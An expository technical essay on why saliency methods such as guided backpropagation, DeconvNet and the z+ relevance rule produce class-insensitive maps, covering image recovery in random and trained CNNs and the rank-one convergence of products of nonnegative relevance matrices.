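The gradient is perpendicular to the patch for both classes and rotates by 180 degrees between them. The guided map is 22.5 degrees from the patch, on opposite sides for the two classes, so it rotates by only 45 degrees. DeconvNet also uses the weights of the four inactive filters. If the signs keep alternating around the circle, it adds the filters at −45, 45, 135 and 225 degrees, which sum to zero.

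If four filters each have a weight of +1 or −1, there are sixteen possible combinations of weights. Averaged over all sixteen, the gradient is zero, while the guided map is half the sum of the four filters, which is exactly parallel to the patch. This calculation is a small-scale version of the proof of Theorem 1.

Unlike the gradient, which can point in any direction, a nonzero guided patch sum always lies less than 90 degrees from its patch, for any number of filters and any class. This is because it is a sum of active filters with nonnegative weights, and every active filter has a positive inner product with the patch.

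### What max-pooling supplies to DeconvNet

DeconvNet did produce recognizable pictures in practice, which Theorem 2 seems to rule out. Max-pooling explains the discrepancy. Nie and colleagues add a pooling layer between the ReLU and the fully connected layer, so that only the largest activation in each window receives a backward signal.

An inactive unit outputs zero, so max pooling can select it only if every unit in its window is inactive. Nearly all selected units are therefore active, and the pooling switches block the backward signal at most inactive units, as the forward mask would. If max pooling selected exactly the active units, the DeconvNet formula would become the guided backpropagation formula.

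The match is imperfect because max-pooling can discard an active unit that has a larger neighbour, and can select an inactive unit when the whole window is zero. If the four units in a 2 by 2 window were independent, all four would be inactive one time in sixteen. The real rate is higher because neighbouring patches overlap, so a filter tends to be active or inactive at all of them together. Nie and colleagues conclude that DeconvNet can never recover the image perfectly, however many filters there are, and suggest that this may explain the texture-like patterns in its maps.

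Random errors in the mask would not be enough for that conclusion. In one-bit compressed sensing, the estimate still points along the signal if a constant fraction of less than half the signs flip at random, although it takes more measurements. Errors from pooling, however, are systematic. Max pooling selects a unit when its filter responds more strongly to its own patch than to the neighbouring patches, so the selected filters are biased toward the difference between patches as well as toward the patch itself. Adding filters does not remove this bias. It also affects guided backpropagation once a network has pooling, although less visibly.

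The results were consistent with the main argument. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to the random network, the DeconvNet map changed from noise to a recognizable cat. The other two methods gave similar results to before.

An earlier experiment on a trained network supported the same conclusion. Springenberg and colleagues inserted 2 by 2 max-pooling into their pooling-free ImageNet network after training, only to obtain switches. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches, but DeconvNet failed completely without them.

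### How many filters are enough

Theorem 1 requires a sufficiently large number of filters. Nie and colleagues estimate this number with a result from Lugosi and Mendelson's *Sub-Gaussian estimators of the mean of a random vector* (2017). With high probability, the average of $N$ masked filters is within $\epsilon$ of its expected value if $N$ is roughly $p/\epsilon^2$, ignoring some smaller factors, where $p$ is the number of weights in a filter. A 3 by 3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 takes roughly $27/0.01=2{,}700$ filters. Nie and colleagues describe this as on the order of a thousand filters and call it a mild requirement.

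Most of what Lugosi and Mendelson prove is about a different estimator, which uses a kind of median and suits data with extreme values. A backward pass computes a plain sum. The relevant result is the classical one they start from: for Gaussian data, the error of the plain average is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{N}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_{\max}\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance over all $p$ entries and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance in any one direction. For masked filters the total variance is about $p\sigma^2/2$, so the first term grows with the square root of the filter size.

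This error is an absolute length proportional to $\sigma$, as is the length of the average masked filter, $0.4\,\sigma$. An error of 0.1 is modest if $\sigma$ is 1, but with the experiment's $\sigma$ of 0.1 it would be two and a half times as long as the average it is supposed to estimate. How noisy a map looks depends on the ratio of the error to the average, and $\sigma$ cancels out of that ratio.

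The bound also leaves out the random class weights. Each term $[u_{ij}]^+m_{ij}w_i$ has a mean squared length of $p\sigma^4/4$, so the random part of a sum of $N$ terms has a length of about $\sqrt{Np}\,\sigma^2/2$. The average part has length $N\sigma^2/2\pi$. The ratio of noise to image in one patch sum is therefore about

$$\pi\sqrt{p/N} .$$

With 2,700 filters of 27 weights each, the ratio of noise to image is 0.31, so the sum is a fairly good copy of the patch. A ratio of 0.1 would require about 27,000 filters. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, which gives a ratio of about 2, so a single patch sum contains more noise than image.

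Guided backpropagation nevertheless gives clear pictures with few filters, partly because the patches overlap. In the cat experiment, a pixel lies in about twelve patches on average. Each patch has its own class weights, which cause about two thirds of the noise variance. When the twelve copies of the pixel add up, this part of the noise largely averages out, while the image part remains because it is the same in every copy.

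Nie and colleagues tested whether small filters matter by using a fully connected network, which in effect has one patch, the whole image of 150,528 numbers. With 4,096 hidden units, the ratio above is about 19, and all three methods produced noise. They then varied the width of both networks and looked at the guided backpropagation maps. The convolutional network had 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters, and the fully connected network had 5,000, 10,000, 40,000 or 70,000 hidden units. To save computation, they gave the fully connected network a cat photograph reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

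Both kinds of map improved with width, but the fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units still did worse than the convolutional network with 64 filters. The fully connected network's first layer has 860 million weights, compared with 9,408 in the convolutional layer. Nie and colleagues conclude that the backward ReLU and local connections are the two main causes of clear guided backpropagation maps.

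Their bound does not predict this last comparison. The ratio $p/N$ is 0.18 for the 70,000 hidden units and 2.3 for the 64 filters, so by the bound alone the fully connected network should do better. Averaging over overlapping patches makes up for at least part of the difference, because the fully connected network has only one patch. Nie and colleagues also judged the maps by eye on one photograph, and a viewer can recognize a cat even with a lot of noise. The experiment is good evidence that small overlapping filters help, but weaker evidence for the formula.

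### Patches of unequal length

The last step of the proof assumes that all patches have the same length. Photographs do not satisfy this, and without the assumption the map is

$$\frac{N\sigma^2}{2\pi}\sum_j\frac{1}{\|y_j\|}\,D_j^TD_j\,x .$$

$D_j^TD_jx$ is the image with everything outside patch $j$ set to zero. Each pixel's value is multiplied by a factor that is larger when the patches containing it have smaller norms.

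For example, a four-pixel image $(1,2,10,20)$ can be split into two non-overlapping patches, $(1,2)$ and $(10,20)$, with lengths 2.24 and 22.4. The recovered image is proportional to $(0.45,0.89,0.45,0.89)$, which keeps the pattern inside each patch but loses the tenfold difference between them. Guided backpropagation in a random network therefore returns a contrast-normalized copy of the image, in which faint detail is as strong as bold detail. If preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training images, the faint regions are those closest to that average.

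Assuming that every pixel lies in the same number of patches is also a simplification, because pixels at the border lie in fewer patches than pixels in the middle. With 7 by 7 filters that move two pixels at a time, even the pixels in the middle lie in 9, 12 or 16 patches depending on their position, which creates a regular grid of brighter and darker pixels on the map.

Neither correction makes the map depend on the class. The scaling factors come from the image and the layout of the filters, so the map still shows the input.

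### Deeper networks

In a deeper network, the first layer's units connect to the logit only through the layers above, so the backward signals from those layers replace the class weights $u_{ij}$ in the formula. Proposition 1 in the paper states that, for independent Gaussian weights with mean zero, these signals are also approximately independent Gaussians with mean zero. They would then behave just like the class weights, so depth would make hardly any difference.

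The proof looks at one unit $q$ in the first layer. Under guided backpropagation, its signal is

$$\sum_t \gamma_{qt}\,b_t\,[g_t]^+ ,$$

where $\gamma_{qt}$ is the weight from $q$ to unit $t$ in the second layer, $b_t$ is the forward mask of unit $t$, and $g_t$ is the backward signal that arrives at $t$. The mask depends slightly on $\gamma_{qt}$, because $q$ is one of the inputs that decide whether $t$ is active. Nie and colleagues drop this one input from the mask, on the grounds that $t$ has many others. The weight $\gamma_{qt}$ is then independent of everything else in its term, and the sum has mean zero.

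This step is wrong for guided backpropagation, because the argument of Theorem 1 also applies to the second layer, with the first layer's activations in place of the patch. On average, the weights of active units in the second layer point along those activations, so the signals they send back do too, and the mean of those signals is not zero. The dependence that the proof drops is tiny in each term, but it has the same sign in all of them. For a fully connected layer as wide as the one below it, the ratio $\pi\sqrt{p/N}$ equals $\pi$, so the part along the activations is about a third as long as the random part, and widening both layers together does not shrink that fraction.

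The approximation is much safer for the gradient map. Researchers commonly assume that the weights in the backward pass are independent of the same weights in the forward pass. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) proves that this assumption gives the right answer for a quantity built from the gradients of very wide random networks, provided the last layer's weights have mean zero, are independent of all other weights and occur nowhere else in the network. A weight matrix can interact with its own transpose only along a path through the last layer, and weights with mean zero cancel that interaction.

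Yang also gives a case where the condition fails and the assumption leads to a wrong result. His theorem is about true gradients, but the same reasoning explains what goes wrong in guided backpropagation. The backward ReLU turns the last layer's weights into numbers with a positive average, so the interaction no longer cancels. DeconvNet without pooling does not have this problem because it has no forward mask.

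The mistake makes image recovery stronger than Proposition 1 implies. A unit that is strongly active has a filter close to the direction of its patch, and these units now receive larger signals on average. If the signals were exactly proportional to the activations, the average term would be proportional to

$$E\big[[w^Ty_j]^+\,w\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y_j ,$$

which is a copy of the patch with its length intact, so even the contrast normalization would disappear. The part of the signal that follows the activations is also common to all classes, and it should make their maps more alike. Zheng and colleagues point out the same dependence between layers and replace the independence argument with a different theorem, which also does without Gaussian weights.

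The experiments with deep random networks fit the image recovery explanation well. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet both reproduced the cat photograph down to its fine details, while the gradient map was noise. The results were the same for photographs of a dog, a panda, a forest and a mastiff. The maps from a random ResNet-50 were similar but had a grid-like texture. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. Nie and colleagues conjecture that these connections cause the texture, and they leave the analysis for later work.

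They also measured class-insensitivity on 10,000 ImageNet test images. For each image, they picked two logits at random, computed a map for each and measured the distance between the maps. In the random VGG-16, the average distance was much larger for the gradient map than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. A random network's logits have no meaning, so this measurement cannot show whether a map misses a real reason for a decision. Testing that requires a trained network, where the filters no longer point in all directions equally and the proof of Theorem 1 does not directly apply.

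## Partial image recovery in a trained network

Training destroys the symmetry among the filters that Theorem 1 relies on. It also adjusts the later weights to suit the filters below them, so the class weights are no longer independent of the filters, and the average of their product need not equal the product of their averages. Yet the guided backpropagation maps of a trained VGG-16 do not depend on the class.

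Nie and colleagues explain this differently. Trained filters respond to only some patches, so the other patches drop out of the map. Each unit in fc1, the first fully connected layer, then sends back nearly the same map of the remaining patches. A weighted sum of identical maps with nonnegative weights is the same map up to scale, whatever the class. Only this last step has a proof. The claim about patches rests mainly on what trained filters look like, and the claim about fc1 rests on two histograms.

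### Patches that activate no filter

In the earlier example with eight evenly spaced filters in a plane, every patch activates three or four filters. Suppose training leaves only the filters at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. Any patch between 180 and 270 degrees is then more than 90 degrees from all of them, so the forward mask removes every filter and guided backpropagation returns nothing for that patch. Nie and colleagues call such a region a dead zone.

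The map recovers patches outside the dead zone in distorted form. A patch at 22.5 degrees activates all three filters, but their sum points at 45 degrees. So even with equal class weights, the map shows a combination of the network's filters instead of the original patch.

First-layer filters in real networks mostly detect edges. The weights of an edge filter roughly sum to zero, as in the two-pixel filter $(1,-1)$, which gives zero on any patch of uniform brightness. Nie and colleagues infer that the first layer drops patches without edges and that the higher convolutional layers drop more. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional drawing and don't count how many real patches activate no filters.

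The inference is weaker for faint edges than for flat areas. The forward mask records only whether a response is positive. If a network has both filters $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, even a faint edge activates one of them and passes the mask as easily as a strong edge does. Max-pooling and the higher layers would have to remove faint edges, and Zheng and colleagues do find that a trained VGG-16 loses colour in its lowest layers but background in its higher ones.

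### One picture from 4,096 units

Let $G_m(x)$ be the guided backpropagation map that starts from unit $m$ of fc1 alone. Let $c_m^k$ be the signal that reaches this unit when the pass starts from class $k$, after the forward mask and the backward ReLU, so that $c_m^k$ is never negative. The argument is then

$$\text{map}_k \;\approx\; \sum_m c_m^k\, G_m(x) \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_m c_m^k\Big) F(x),$$

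where $F(x)$ is the one picture that the convolutional layers return for any unit. The class affects only the sum in brackets. That sum sets the brightness of the map, which rescaling removes.

The conclusion holds even if the pictures are only similar. If every pair of pictures has a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, so does every pair of nonnegative mixtures of them. Mixtures with negative coefficients can be much less similar. For example, $(10,10)$ and $(10,9)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.999, and any nonnegative mixture of them points in a direction between the two, but subtracting the second from the first gives $(0,1)$, which resembles neither. The gradient map uses coefficients of both signs, so it can magnify small differences between the units' pictures.

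The evidence that the pictures are similar is weak. Nie and colleagues picked two fc1 units at random, numbers 26 and 44, and plotted histograms of their incoming weights. Both histograms were narrow and roughly Gaussian, with nearly the same shape. The researchers concluded from this that backpropagating from any two units gives almost the same picture.

A histogram shows the values of the weights but not which input each weight belongs to. Units with weights $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ have identical histograms but respond most strongly to opposite inputs. A small spread does not help either if the weights centre on zero, because rescaling the map removes the effect of their overall size.

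If the weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, it is possible to calculate how similar two units are. Each fc1 unit has 25,088 incoming weights, so the two weight vectors are almost exactly perpendicular. The backward ReLU keeps only the positive entries, and the cosine similarity of what remains is about

$$\frac{E\big[[w]^+\big]^2}{E\big[([w]^+)^2\big]}=\frac{\sigma^2/2\pi}{\sigma^2/2}=\frac1\pi\approx 0.32 .$$

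The two signals are far from identical at this point, so the rest of the similarity must come from the convolutional layers. If those layers were very wide and also had independent Gaussian weights, each further backward ReLU would bring the signals closer. Their cosine similarity would be 0.49 after the second ReLU, 0.60 after the third and about 0.91 after the thirteenth, the last before the pixels. Trained weights are not independent, so the calculation shows how near-identical pictures could arise but doesn't prove that they do in VGG-16.

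The first step of the formula is also only approximate, although Nie and colleagues write it as an equality. Guided backpropagation maps are not additive, as the small network with two classes showed. This gap is easier to close, because a fixed linear combination of independent Gaussian weight vectors is itself a Gaussian weight vector. If every such vector leads to the picture $F(x)$, the combination does too, so there is no need to add pictures.

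### Mixing trained and random layers

Nie and colleagues also tested the conclusion directly, on versions of VGG-16 in which some layers had trained weights and others had random ones. In one series, they loaded the trained weights up to a certain layer and left all later layers random. The guided map lost more and more of the image as they extended the trained weights from the first layer to the eleventh. Extending them through the last five layers hardly changed the map, although those layers hold 93% of the network's weights.

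In a second series, Nie and colleagues randomized the weights of one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others. Randomizing the first layer made the map blurry. The map stayed clean when they randomized the fifth or the eleventh layer, but much of the background was still visible with the fifth randomized and none with the eleventh. They conclude that the earlier convolutional layers matter more than the later ones, and further photographs gave consistent results. They made all of these comparisons by eye.

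The blur in the second series is surprising given Theorem 1, since a VGG-16 with random weights in every layer reproduces a photograph in fine detail. A likely reason is that the second layer was trained on the outputs of edge detectors. When it receives the outputs of random filters instead, it may weight them so unevenly that their errors no longer average out. Nie and colleagues do not test this.

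Adebayo and colleagues also randomized one layer at a time, in Inception v3 and in smaller networks, but found guided backpropagation maps almost unchanged whichever layer they chose. Guided backpropagation does depend on the early layers, and the disagreement is probably due to a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed.

### Changing the class and changing the image

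Nie and colleagues repeated their distance measurement on the trained VGG-16, using two random logits for each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance was again much larger for the gradient map than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet. It was slightly larger for DeconvNet than for guided backpropagation, which they take as a sign of a trade-off between a cleaner picture and sensitivity to the class.

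The small distances are better evidence than the large ones. A small distance shows that the class barely affects the map, while a large one can come from noise, because two unrelated noise maps of length one are about 1.41 apart. The gradient map also had a large distance in the random network, whose logits are meaningless.

In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the network's error. The trained VGG-16 then classified the photograph as "busby", a tall fur hat, and the set of active units in its intermediate layers changed, but a person would still see the same panda. A map that explains the decision should therefore change a lot, while a map that redraws the image should hardly change. The gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation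 and DeconvNet maps stayed almost the same.

This comparison uses only one image, and both the pixels and the explained class changed, because each map explained the class that the network predicted for that version of the photograph. Gradient maps are noisy enough that a small change to the pixels might alter them even for a fixed class. Computing maps for both classes on both versions would separate the two effects. The result for guided backpropagation is clear anyway, since its maps looked the same despite both changes.

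### What "partial" leaves in the map

The last step of guided backpropagation multiplies by $W_1^T$, so every map is a sum of first-layer filters placed at different positions in the image. The early convolutional layers largely determine which image patches appear in the map. The recovery is partial because some patches are missing and the rest are reproduced only as well as the first-layer filters can represent them. The map therefore carries information about the network, but mostly about its early layers.

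Nie and colleagues compared guided backpropagation maps of three photographs with the output of an edge detector, which subtracts from each pixel its neighbour on the left and so highlights every change in brightness from left to right. The pictures looked very similar at first glance. The visible effect of the trained weights was that guided backpropagation left out some of the background, while the edge detector marked edges everywhere.

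Adebayo and colleagues show that edges can appear even without a backward ReLU. They analysed a network with one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a final sum over all positions. With $m_j$ for the forward mask of the unit at patch $j$, the gradient in this network is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}=\sum_j m_j\,D_j^T w ,$$

so each active unit adds a copy of the filter $w$ at the position of its own patch. Within a uniform region all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. The value changes only where the pattern of active units changes, and this tends to happen at edges. In this case the forward mask alone draws the outline.

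Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits with randomly shuffled labels, until the networks had memorized more than 95% of them. The guided maps looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps therefore reflect training somewhat, but someone looking at them could easily mistake a network trained on shuffled labels for a working one.

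The architecture also affects the maps. Nie and colleagues found that maps from a trained ResNet-50 were much like those from VGG-16, except for a grid-like texture they had also seen with the random ResNet-50. They suspect that the skip connections cause it. The first layer may also contribute, because its 7 by 7 filters move two pixels at a time, and that layout produces a regular grid even in a network with one convolutional layer. VGG-16's filters are 3 by 3 and move one pixel at a time, so every pixel away from the border lies in the same number of patches, nine.

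### Stored masks and pooling positions

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, had already questioned whether such maps reveal much about the chosen unit. They treated the gradient map, DeconvNet and a hybrid called DeSaliNet (essentially guided backpropagation) as networks that run in reverse. A reversed network has two inputs, the starting vector and the information stored during the forward pass, which they call bottleneck information. This consists of the pooling switches and, for the gradient map and DeSaliNet, the forward masks.

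One experiment tested whether the stored information or the starting point of the backward pass matters more. It ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an older image classifier, and kept the stored information fixed. It then started separate backward passes from the most active unit in a layer, from another unit chosen at random, and from a random nonnegative mixture of all units in the layer. The maps barely differed, especially when the pass started from the last layer.

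This was also true of the gradient map, which seems to contradict Nie and colleagues. The two findings are compatible if the bright region stays in place while the individual pixel values change. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the maps by eye, whereas Nie and colleagues also measured distances pixel by pixel. Adebayo and colleagues similarly got different results by eye and by measurement when they multiplied the gradient by the input. The outline of a bird stayed visible after they randomized several blocks of Inception v3, but the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost at once.

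Mahendran and Vedaldi then measured how much of the image the stored information contains. They trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's output, with or without the masks and switches. With both, the reconstruction error was 15% lower than with the switches alone and 46% lower than with the masks alone, so the switches hold more of the image than the masks.

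The backward ReLU, however, mattered more than the switches for producing a clear map. Mahendran and Vedaldi tried eight combinations of rules on a photograph of a trilobite, and only those with a backward ReLU recovered its edges. The hybrid's picture was still clear, arguably crisper than DeconvNet's, when they ignored the switches and sent each signal to the centre of its pooling window. Theorem 1 gives the same result, since it requires the backward ReLU and the forward mask but no pooling.

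The stored information can still locate objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi gave the maps to GrabCut, a standard program for cutting an object out of its background, and tested the results on 4,276 ImageNet photographs. They scored each result by dividing the overlap between the predicted and true regions by the total area the two cover. With AlexNet, the gradient map scored 57.1%, the hybrid 55.6% and DeconvNet 48.3%, while a fixed blob used for every photograph scored 46.3%. Only 215 of the 445 object categories were among the classes the network had learned, so the gradient map and the hybrid pick out whatever object the network detects, whether or not it was trained to classify that object.

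In *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) extended this idea to layer-wise relevance propagation. On AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, the maps for a network's top three classes were almost identical to each other and to a map for ten classes picked at random from the top hundred. Gu and colleagues argue that this happens because the masks and switches let relevance reach the same units whichever class it starts from.

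Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and results from the small two-class network support them. The gradient map, the z-rule and the z+ rule all use the same active units in that network, yet the first two give nearly opposite maps for the two classes. The masks determine which units can receive a signal, but the weights determine how much each unit receives and with what sign. The z+ rule uses only the positive weights.

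## Why a long product of nonnegative matrices becomes rank one

Sixt and colleagues trace the z+ rule's insensitivity to later layers to the product of its nonnegative relevance matrices,

$$C_k=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_k^+ ,$$

which carries relevance from layer $k$ down to the pixels. It has one row for each pixel and one column for each unit of layer $k$. Column $i$ is the map that results when unit $i$ starts with a relevance of 1 and every other unit in the layer starts with 0. If $C_k$ has rank one, all these maps are the same picture up to scale, and nothing above layer $k$ can change that picture.

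### The theorem

Sixt and colleagues consider an endless sequence of nonnegative matrices $A_1,A_2,\dots$, each of the right size to multiply the next, with sizes that stay below some bound. They assume that the matrices approach a limit as the sequence goes on. If the sizes vary, the matrices of each size must approach a limit of their own. No column of the limit may be zero, and no two of its columns may be orthogonal. Two nonnegative columns are orthogonal only if there is no row in which both have a positive entry. Theorem 1 in the paper then states that

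$$\prod_{i=1}^{\infty}A_i=\bar c\,\gamma^T ,$$

a matrix of rank one. Hajnal (1976) and Friedland (2006) had proved similar results for square matrices. Sixt and colleagues give their own proof, which works with the angles between columns.

### New columns are mixtures of old ones

Column $i$ of $C_{k+1}$ is $C_k$ times column $i$ of $Z_{k+1}^+$, so it is a sum of the columns of $C_k$ weighted by the entries of column $i$ of $Z_{k+1}^+$. These weights are never negative. If we draw the columns of $C_k$ as arrows from the origin, they span a cone, and every sum with nonnegative weights lies in that cone. The columns of $C_{k+1}$ therefore span a cone that is no wider than the old one.

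For example, take a matrix whose columns $(3,1)$ and $(1,3)$ are 53 degrees apart. Multiplying it on the right by the matrix with rows $(2,1)$ and $(1,2)$ mixes the columns into $(7,5)$ and $(5,7)$, which are 19 degrees apart. Multiplying by the same matrix again gives $(19,17)$ and $(17,19)$, which are 6 degrees apart.

To prove that the cone cannot widen, let $s_k$ be the smallest cosine similarity between any two columns of $C_k$, and let $v_1,v_2,\dots$ be those columns rescaled to length one. Any two columns of $C_{k+1}$ have the form $\sum_i a_iv_i$ and $\sum_j b_jv_j$ with nonnegative coefficients. Their cosine similarity is

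$$\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,v_i^Tv_j}{\|\sum_i a_iv_i\|\;\|\sum_j b_jv_j\|}\;\ge\;\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_ib_j\,v_i^Tv_j}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j}\;\ge\;s_k .$$

The first inequality holds because the length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. The second holds because every product $v_i^Tv_j$ is at least $s_k$. So $s_{k+1}\ge s_k$, and since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the sequence converges.

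It remains to show that it levels off at 1. Sixt and colleagues suppose that it stops short and derive a contradiction: the similarity would have to keep growing by a fixed factor unless the limit matrix had one of the excluded forms. A shorter argument also gives the size of each step. The terms with $i=j$ in the sum above contain $v_i^Tv_i=1$, which is more than $s_k$. Keeping track of this surplus gives

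$$1-s_{k+1}\;\le\;(1-\omega)(1-s_k),\qquad \omega=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sum_i a_i\,\sum_j b_j},$$

where $a$ and $b$ belong to the two columns of $C_{k+1}$ that are furthest apart. The number $\omega$ is positive exactly when the corresponding columns of $Z_{k+1}^+$ are not orthogonal. If $\omega$ stays above some positive value at every step, the cone closes at least exponentially fast.

For nonnegative matrices in general, $\omega$ may not stay above a positive value. The coefficients $a_i$ include the lengths of the old columns, and those lengths can grow without limit. The published proof treats the coefficients as bounded, and the theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is

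$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^n=\begin{pmatrix}1&2^n-1\\0&2^n\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ are neither zero nor orthogonal, but the angle between the columns of $A^n$ never falls below 45 degrees. The second column roughly doubles in size at each step, so the first column contributes a shrinking share of the new second column, 1/7 of its total at the second power, 1/15 at the third and 1/31 at the fourth.

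The last lines of the proof also exclude columns with a single nonzero entry, such as $(1,0)$, although the theorem's statement does not mention them. Even this exclusion does not guarantee that the columns converge to the same direction. The matrix with columns $(1,1,0)$, $(1,1,0)$ and $(1,1,5)$ has no such column, yet in its powers the first two columns always point along $(1,1,0)$ while the third approaches the direction $(1,1,3)$.

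### Columns that sum to one

Relevance matrices do not have this problem, because the columns of their products cannot grow. Column $i$ of $Z_l^+$ contains the shares into which unit $i$ divides its relevance, and these shares add up to one. Each column of a product of such matrices is a weighted average of columns that add up to one, so it also adds up to one. The columns of $C_k$ therefore have lengths between $1/\sqrt m$ and 1, where $m$ is the number of pixel values. This gives $\omega$ a positive lower bound if the columns of the limit matrix are not orthogonal, and the theorem is true for matrices whose columns add up to one.

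Unit column sums also determine what the limit looks like. If the columns of a rank-one matrix all have the same sum, they are equal. Call this common column $p$. The backward pass for class $k$ starts from the logit $f_k(x)$ in position $k$ and zeros elsewhere, so the map is

$$R_0=C_n\,f_k(x)\,v_k=f_k(x)\,p .$$

The vector $p$ divides one unit of relevance among the pixels in the same way for every class. It depends on the photograph and the early layers. The class and the last layer's weights affect the map only through the logit. Rescaling the map removes the logit's size, so only its sign can still make a visible difference. Sixt and colleagues found that new random weights in the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of the whole map, so they also had to compare each map with the inverted original.

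The deep Taylor rules for pixels fit the same scheme, because they also use nonnegative shares that add up to one. Biases complicate it slightly, because they also take a share of the relevance. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) reports that, on 200 photographs, the z+ rule assigned an average of 16% of VGG-16's logit to bias inputs, and that pixels and biases together accounted for the logit to within 0.2 millionths. Because of the bias share, the pixel entries of a column add up to less than one, by an amount that can vary from class to class. If the pixel part of $C_n$ has rank one, this variation affects only the brightness of the map.

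### A random walk from the class to the pixels

Gibaru and Nyiri describe a relevance rule as a "backward transition law", which specifies what share of each unit's relevance goes to each unit below. When no share is negative, this law defines a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next step depend only on the current position. The entry of $C_n$ for a pixel and a class is then the probability that a random walk starting at that class ends at that pixel. Zhang and colleagues used the same random walk to derive Excitation Backprop.

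The probability is the sum over every path through the network of the product of the shares along that path. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake et al., 2026) builds a general theory on this correspondence between relevance and probability. Each path has a relevance, just as a sequence of events has a joint probability, and the relevance of a unit is the sum of the relevances of all paths through it.

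In most Markov chains, the position after many steps hardly depends on the starting point. To see why, suppose one random walker starts from the logit for "cat" and another from the logit for "dog", and both move down one layer at a time. If they land on the same unit, they have the same probabilities for every later step, so they can move together from then on without changing either walker's probabilities. The maps for the two classes can therefore differ by no more than the probability that the walkers reach the pixels without meeting.

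In *Diffusion of Context and Credit Information in Markovian Models*, Bengio and Frasconi studied the same effect in sequence models, where time steps take the place of layers, to find out why these models have trouble learning that an early event matters much later. Training sends a credit signal backward through time by multiplying it by one matrix per step. The product of these matrices approaches rank one, so the signal becomes the same for every state the model could have been in long ago. The same thing happens in relevance propagation to the signal that should distinguish one class from another.

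### Ten layers of two units

Suppose a network has two pixels and ten layers of two units, and every layer has the same relevance matrix:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The starting vectors for the two classes, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, differ by $(1,-1)$. Multiplying this difference by $A$ gives $(0.3,-0.3)$, so each layer multiplies the gap between the two classes by 0.3. After two layers, the columns of the product are $(0.61,0.39)$ and $(0.52,0.48)$. After ten layers, the gap has shrunk by a factor of $0.3^{10}$, about 0.000006, and both columns round to $(0.5714,0.4286)$. The limit $p$ is $(4/7,3/7)$, the only vector that $A$ leaves unchanged and whose entries sum to one.

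Now replace the matrix of a single layer with

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.9\\0.9&0.1\end{pmatrix},$$

which nearly swaps the two units. The table gives the first pixel's share of the relevance when the pass starts from the first class.

| Layer that receives the new matrix | First pixel's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.571 |
| 1 (next to the pixels) | 0.443 |
| 2 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.560 |
| 5 | 0.570 |
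| 10 (the last) | 0.571 |

The same change moves 13% of the relevance when made in layer 1 but only about 0.001% when made in layer 10, because of the order of multiplication. The matrix of layer 10 is at the right end of the product, so it can only mix the columns of $A^9$. Those columns already agree to four decimal places, so any mixture gives almost the same map. The matrix of layer 1 is at the left end, so changing it changes the columns themselves.

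In a real network, changing one layer's weights also changes the activations of the layers above it, and therefore their relevance matrices, which are all further to the right in the product. For example, changing the weights of fc2 changes the matrices of fc2 and fc3 but not the matrices closer to the pixels.

### The contraction coefficient

The factor 0.3 generalizes to any matrix $Z$ whose columns $z_1,z_2,\dots$ are nonnegative and add up to one. Its contraction coefficient is half the largest L1 distance between two columns, where the L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between entries:

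$$\tau(Z)=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\|z_i-z_k\|_1 .$$

For $A$ this is $(0.3+0.3)/2 = 0.3$. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if all columns are equal. *Soft Separation for Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2026) credits the formula to Dobrushin (1956), and *Dual Seminorms, Ergodic Coefficients and Semicontraction Theory* (2022) traces the underlying inequality to Andrey Markov's 1906 work, as Eugene Seneta, a historian of the subject, documented.

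An equivalent formula, which appears in *Dobrushin's ergodicity coefficient for Markov operators on cones* (2013), connects the coefficient to the two walkers:

$$\tau(Z)=1-\min_{i,k}\sum_j\min(z_{ji},z_{ki}) .$$

The sum is the overlap of two columns, and it is the highest possible probability that walkers on units $i$ and $k$ land on the same unit in the next step. The columns $(0.7,0.3)$ and $(0.4,0.6)$ overlap by $0.4+0.3=0.7$, so the walkers land on different units with probability 0.3. Some texts, including *Economic Networks* (2022), call the overlap the Markov–Dobrushin coefficient, so in those texts a large value means fast merging.

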